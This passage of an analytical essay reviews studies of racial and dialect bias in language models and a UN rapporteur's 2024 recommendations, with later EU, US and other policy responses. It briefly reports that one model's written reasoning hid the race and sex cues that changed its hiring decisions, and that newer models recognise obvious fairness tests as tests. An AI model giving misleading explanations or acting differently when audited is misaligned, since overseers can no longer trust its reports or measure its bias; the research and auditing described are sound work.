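She cites no test of racial bias in a chatbot's answers, though one had been available as a preprint since March 2024, three months before her report.

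### Dialect and the limits of human feedback

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar, with translations into standard American English, and also used unpaired tweets in both dialects. In prompts that never mentioned race, they asked the models to complete a sentence about what the writer tends to be like, then compared the probabilities of different adjectives.

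When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show which speakers the models are prejudiced against, but they can't predict verdicts because no court would decide a case this way.

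Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to stop them producing racist text. Hofmann and colleagues' most important result comes from comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of adjectives about African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. The training improved the model's explicit descriptions of African Americans without significantly reducing its bias against speakers of the dialect, which is close to the colour-blind approach that Achiume criticised in 2020.

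### Names in hiring and medicine

Later research on names has found a different pattern. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a telephone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or White name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

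Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) found larger biases in the same direction. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% even though the model was still told not to discriminate. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

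This doesn't fit well with a simple account in which AI reproduces past prejudice. But a preference for Black applicants is still a distinction based on race, and an employer who never chose it would struggle to defend it as a deliberate measure to widen access.

Comparing paired applications exposed bias that the models' explanations did not reveal. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who asked for reasons would have received a plausible but irrelevant answer.

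Their repair works inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these for inputs associated with Black people and for inputs associated with White people, and took the difference as a "race direction", u, scaled to length one. They then edited each activation v as follows:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages −2 and the other 4, the edit moves every activation to 1 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

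The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. But the method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks applied it only to open models, and a company that rents a closed model can't use it without the developer's help. They tested only for gaps between Black and White people and between men and women.

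Newer models may show less racial bias on this measure. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of 36 planned comparisons between names showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The study was precise enough to rule out, in hiring but not in lending or triage, a ranking penalty of the size reported in earlier work. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings, at least as much as any racial effect the researchers measured.

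They also found that models nearly always identified an obvious fairness test as one. The models ranked candidates equal every time when they differed only in race, and also when they differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. Still, an auditor will learn very little from such a test.

Results in medicine are similar, with wider margins of error. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on written cases, varying the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and every difference in rated pain was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. Their estimates for opioids were much less precise, and the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of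 about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than race or sex. Depending on that choice, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

Some earlier audits found different results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises one with more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher scores. An average across both sexes could hide that pattern. The paper also cites a test in which résumé search software favoured White names in 85% of comparisons.

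### The dialect gap in later models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested the same 19 models on both names and dialect, making the study the clearest comparison of the two. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable when Black names replaced White ones, by an average of 3 percentage points. They were all less likely to do so when African American English replaced standard English, by an average of 31 points. The change in dialect also reduced the share of texts they said sounded professional by 77 points.

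On intelligence, 16 of the 19 models rated speakers of the dialect lower. Lower ratings for "professional" could partly reflect register, since an informal text may deserve a lower mark, but that explanation is weaker for hireability and weaker still for intelligence. The dialect test used only 35 pairs of short texts, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the agreement between models from nine organisations is hard to dismiss.

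Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that outsiders can most easily check. More people would think to swap the names on a résumé than to rewrite the cover letter in another dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to earlier causes. Filters remove much African American English from training data, and the reward models that score answers during training tend to give it lower scores.

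The problem extends beyond the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured which adjectives ten open models associated with tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. Prestige therefore seems to matter as well as race. The study measured word probabilities, not housing decisions. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them.

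Attempts to reduce dialect bias have partly succeeded. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap on some traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets separately. The improvement did not hold consistently when the model compared the two versions side by side, which is closer to how an employer draws up a shortlist.

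The table sets out the main repairs, including the A-level case, where the repair was to stop using the system.

| Defect | Repair | Result | Left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health risk score predicted spending | Predict chronic conditions as well | Excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by about 84% in simulation | Unequal access to doctors and diagnosis |
| Birth calculator lowered scores by race | Version without race | Race no longer lowers the score | Unnecessary earlier caesareans |
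| A-level grades depended on a school's past results | Government withdrew the adjustment | Downgrades reversed | Any bias in teachers' predictions |
| Language models favoured Black and female applicants | Edit the model's activations | Gaps below 2.5% | Other groups, and closed models |
| Language models rated African American English lower | Train on paired texts | Smaller gaps on some traits | Many side-by-side comparisons |

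## The recommendations, the July 2024 debate and what governments did next

Outside researchers, journalists and watchdogs found most of the defects described so far, usually after the systems were in use. Ashwini K.P. wants the law to require earlier checks. She makes 15 recommendations to states, six to businesses and five to the UN.

Five of the 15 recommendations are general. Ashwini K.P. says states should regulate AI with more urgency, base their rules on an understanding of systemic racism, use voluntary standards only to supplement law, help poorer countries share in the benefits of AI, and educate the public about it. The other ten recommendations are about controlling particular systems.

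### A police force buys face recognition

Suppose a police force wants software that compares people passing a street camera with photographs of wanted people. Under these recommendations, the law would require both the vendor and the force to complete human rights due diligence before the camera went live. This means checking for harm to people's rights and preventing it. The assessment would need explicit criteria for racial bias and "thresholds" for the test results.

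Ashwini K.P. doesn't say what the threshold should be or what it should measure. In a hypothetical trial, the software wrongly matches 20 of 10,000 Black faces and 10 of 10,000 white ones. The police then require a closer resemblance before accepting a match, and the errors fall to 4 and 1. The Black error rate has gone from double the white rate to four times it, but the gap has shrunk from 10 errors per 10,000 faces to 3, and people in both groups are less likely to be wrongly matched. The first setting would do better under a legal limit on the ratio, and the second under a limit on the gap.

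The weakest recommendation is that states "consider prohibiting" systems "shown to have unacceptable human rights risks". Ashwini K.P. gives no test for what is unacceptable and doesn't say who has to show it. She includes systems that violate the prohibition of racial discrimination. States that have joined the Convention are already forbidden to use those systems, so asking them only to consider a ban is weaker than what the treaty requires.

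If the police force buys the software, it would have to give the public "full transparency" about automated decisions, including rights of access to information. A suspect would presumably learn that software had first suggested his name. Ashwini does not say whether police could withhold this during an investigation, or how much of its code a vendor could keep secret.

Someone the software wrongly identified could appeal to a body with human reviewers and a mandate to address racial discrimination. The mandate matters because a human reviewer could otherwise be an officer who glances at two similar faces and agrees with the software. Remedies would go beyond money. For the man in New Jersey who spent ten days in jail, they might include compensation, a public acknowledgement of the error and a change in police procedure to prevent a repeat.

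The force would also have to consult marginalised racial and ethnic groups about the system in a "meaningful and effective way". Achiume went further in 2020, when she called for affected communities to hold decision-making roles. A force that consulted residents properly could still buy cameras they opposed.

Regular audits would follow, and these need data on race. To compare error rates, an auditor has to know how many people in each racial group the camera scanned and how many it wrongly matched. Officers can ask the people they stop how they describe themselves, but they can't ask everyone who walked past. The force could use software to guess each person's race from the video, but that software would itself be a tool for ethnic profiling.

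Ashwini K.P. recognises the tension. She says states should collect data according to human rights standards, which she lists as disaggregation, self-identification, transparency, privacy, participation and accountability. Self-identification seems to rule out guessing people's ethnicity from video, but the list otherwise gives little help when two principles conflict, as disaggregation and privacy do here. The force could run a trial with volunteers who have stated their own ethnicity, though they may be easier to recognise than a crowd in the rain. She also doesn't say how often audits should take place or whether the auditor has to be independent of the police.

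Ashwini K.P. recommends that businesses carry out due diligence at every stage, consult affected groups and experts on racism, share information about how their algorithms produce decisions, keep monitoring products for racial bias, train their staff, and support public education. These are responsibilities under UN principles on business and human rights, but they are enforceable only if a state puts them into law or a buyer puts them into a contract. The maker of the American health risk score did some of this, but only after outside researchers had found the bias.

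The recommendations to the UN are even less specific. Ashwini K.P. recommended that UN bodies encourage debate, support cooperation between countries, base their guidance on human rights law, and "play a role" in monitoring AI. The most specific of these recommendations was that the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI focus explicitly on racial discrimination, which its interim report had not mentioned.

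### The debate of 8 July 2024

The governments whose statements are quoted here mostly agreed with Ashwini's account of the problem but said little about what they would change. The European Union's *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024) repeats her remark that AI is not a panacea and accepts that poor data, bad design and deliberate misuse can all lead to discrimination. The EU delegation then presented its new law, the AI Act, as the response.

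Ashwini K.P. had welcomed the Act for mentioning race, banning some uses of AI and offering remedies. But she had objected to its exceptions for law enforcement, immigration and border control, where racial discrimination has a long history. The delegation did not answer this objection. It told the Council that the Act banned systems that use biometric data to classify people by certain protected characteristics, but did not mention that this ban has an exception for law enforcement. It ended by asking her what other best practices she had come across.

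Australia said it was deeply concerned by her findings. DFAT's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024), the foreign ministry's text of the speech, calls for diverse and representative data, diverse development teams, independent oversight and risk assessments. The emphasis on representative data is somewhat at odds with her warning that such data are not enough. The Australian delegate said the government was "exploring mandatory guardrails" for developers and users of AI, but did not mention the New South Wales policing plan that the report criticised. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

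Brazil spoke for a group of Latin American countries and took up one recommendation. According to ISHR, its representative argued that countries need disaggregated data both to legitimise the use of AI and to combat systemic racism. India also spoke (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 9*, 2024), and that month it objected to the report's passage on the Delhi police.

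### What the AI Act allows the police to do

The AI Act is the most detailed law that Ashwini K.P. assessed, but her report can't have shaped its original text because the European Parliament had approved it in March 2024. The Act bans a few practices and allows others, which it classes as high-risk, if developers and users meet duties on matters such as data quality and documentation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text after legislators changed it in July 2026.

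| Police use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public places | Banned since February 2025, except for listed purposes |
| Face recognition on stored footage | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Predicting a person's crimes solely from a profile or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Predicting a person's crimes partly on other grounds | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
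| Forecasting where crimes will occur | Outside the ban on crime prediction |
| Sorting biometric data by race | Outside the ban on inferring race |

The word "solely" makes the ban on predictive policing narrow. The ban also excludes software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. It would not cover PredPol's maps, because they rate places rather than people. It probably would not cover the New South Wales plan either, since officers chose the targets and could ignore the score, or a court tool such as COMPAS, which draws on a defendant's criminal record and leaves the decision to a judge.

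The rules on live face recognition are stricter. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law permitting this. Police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start before applying for approval but must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

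The court or authority must also be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate, which fills the gap on necessity in the 2024 recommendations. But a finding of necessity does not establish equal treatment, because a judge could reasonably find a search for a murder suspect necessary without knowing how often the software misidentifies Black passers-by.

The ban covers only live use for law enforcement. On its face, it does not reach immigration control, and police who run recorded footage through the same software do not need to meet the conditions for its exceptions. The Act also does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the military systems in the report, such as Lavender, even if an EU country bought one.

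### A delay, and a new permission to use racial data

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. They postponed the duties for most high-risk uses, including those in policing, education and border control, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028.

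The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, gives three reasons: technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

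Legislators can easily require due diligence, but a hospital or a software company still has to know which test to run and what result is good enough. European legislators enacted the duty before anyone had settled those details, and then had to postpone it. If the 2024 recommendations lead to a binding duty to assess racial bias with no agreed threshold, that duty could easily be postponed too.

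Critics disagree about what the delay achieved. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Ashwini K.P. wants due diligence for "all" AI technologies, which would extend the burden well beyond high-risk uses. Her text does not distinguish a spelling checker from a police camera, and it is hard to see why both should need the same assessment. But the delay also means that students and suspects affected by these systems must wait another 16 months for protections that the EU had already agreed were necessary.

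In 2026, legislators extended the Act's list of bans to AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and to AI-made child abuse material. They did not change the police exceptions.

One amendment brings the Act closer to the report's position. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, including data on race, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union extended that permission to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI. A permit office could check whether its risk-scoring tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The amendment gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, creating a feedback loop.

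The conditions are much more specific than the list of principles in the 2024 report. An organisation must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, limit their reuse, record its reasons, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked for a strict necessity test and strong safeguards in January 2026, before the law passed.

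These safeguards protect privacy but make auditing somewhat harder. If only the organisation may see the data, an outside auditor may have trouble checking its conclusions. If the organisation deletes the data after correcting a bias once, it will have to collect new data to find out whether the bias has returned. The new rule also expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so an organisation outside the high-risk category can still choose not to check.

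### The United States, Canada and Brazil

American federal policy moved away from the report. Ashwini K.P. had welcomed President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI because it addressed bias and discrimination, but regretted that it did not explicitly mention racial discrimination. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and his administration described the earlier policy as a barrier to American innovation.

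Two later orders concern the substance of her argument. *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, from April 2025, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The administration argued that such rules push employers to consider race in order to avoid lawsuits. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, from July 2025, directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats building concepts such as "systemic racism" into models as a distortion, and cites an image generator that had changed the race of historical figures. On this point the order directly opposes her report, which makes an understanding of systemic racism the foundation of good regulation.

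The administration's worry has some basis, since recent language models favored Black names in hiring tests. But a rule against different treatment works best when race is visible in the input. An effect test is the natural way to catch the same models' bias against African American English. The order on disparate impact did not repeal any statute, so people can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves where the law allows, though they are less likely to have a federal agency's support. The United States also remains a party to the Convention, whose definition of discrimination covers effects.

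Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have imposed binding controls on high-risk systems. It lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister prorogued Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that helps federal departments judge the risks of their own systems, did not depend on the bill.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Ashwini K.P. had reported concerns that the drafters did not effectively consult people of African descent. None of these events looks like a response to her report. The American orders followed a change of president, the Canadian bill lapsed with the rest of the parliamentary agenda, and Brazil's legislation was already pending when she wrote.

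### Later UN work and her own statements

The UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent reached a similar conclusion about regulators. Its December 2024 report said that public and private regulators systematically overlook the problem, which threatens to normalise "the inherent racism of such systems". This seems to conflict with the group's description of the same technologies as "inherently neutral". The group may mean that the tools are neutral until people build them into particular systems, but regulators would find that distinction difficult to apply.

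In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and AI developers about "existential risks" from the competition to build more powerful systems, and called for rules grounded in human rights law. AFP's story on the letter, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026), does not mention race. But on 8 October, Türk told a meeting in Geneva on reparatory justice that AI was already reproducing human biases and "could deepen systemic racism" against Africans and people of African descent.

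In his October speech, he also said that fewer than a quarter of countries have comprehensive anti-discrimination laws, according to allAfrica's *UN Rights Chief Warns AI Bias, Police Discrimination Are Deepening Systemic Racism* (2026). Many of the appeals and remedies proposed in 2024 would depend on such a law. In most countries, people whom an algorithm treated unfairly because of their race may therefore first need a general right to complain about discrimination, whether or not the state regulates AI.

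AI has stayed on the Council's agenda without becoming its main concern. GICJ's *Confronting structural racism beyond legal commitments*, an advocacy group's account of the 2026 session, records that regional groups again raised algorithmic bias. Ashwini K.P. moved on to other subjects in her annual reports. Her 2025 report dealt with intersectionality, the way race combines with sex, class and other characteristics. Australia had asked her in 2024 how to protect women and girls who face several kinds of discrimination from AI, but she probably chose the subject herself. GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Contemporary Forms of Racism* (2025) describes intersectionality as central to her plans for the mandate. In July 2026 the Council discussed her report on racism and sport.

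Ashwini K.P. spoke about AI again at a conference in Qatar in May 2025. Much of her speech repeated the 2024 report, but she added that developers should make AI decisions explainable, and she no longer qualified her call for bans. "Systems with unacceptable risks must be banned," she said, according to Gulf Times' *Develop AI regulatory frameworks to ensure rights, inclusion of marginalised, says expert* (2025). The newspaper's account gives no test for deciding which risks are unacceptable.
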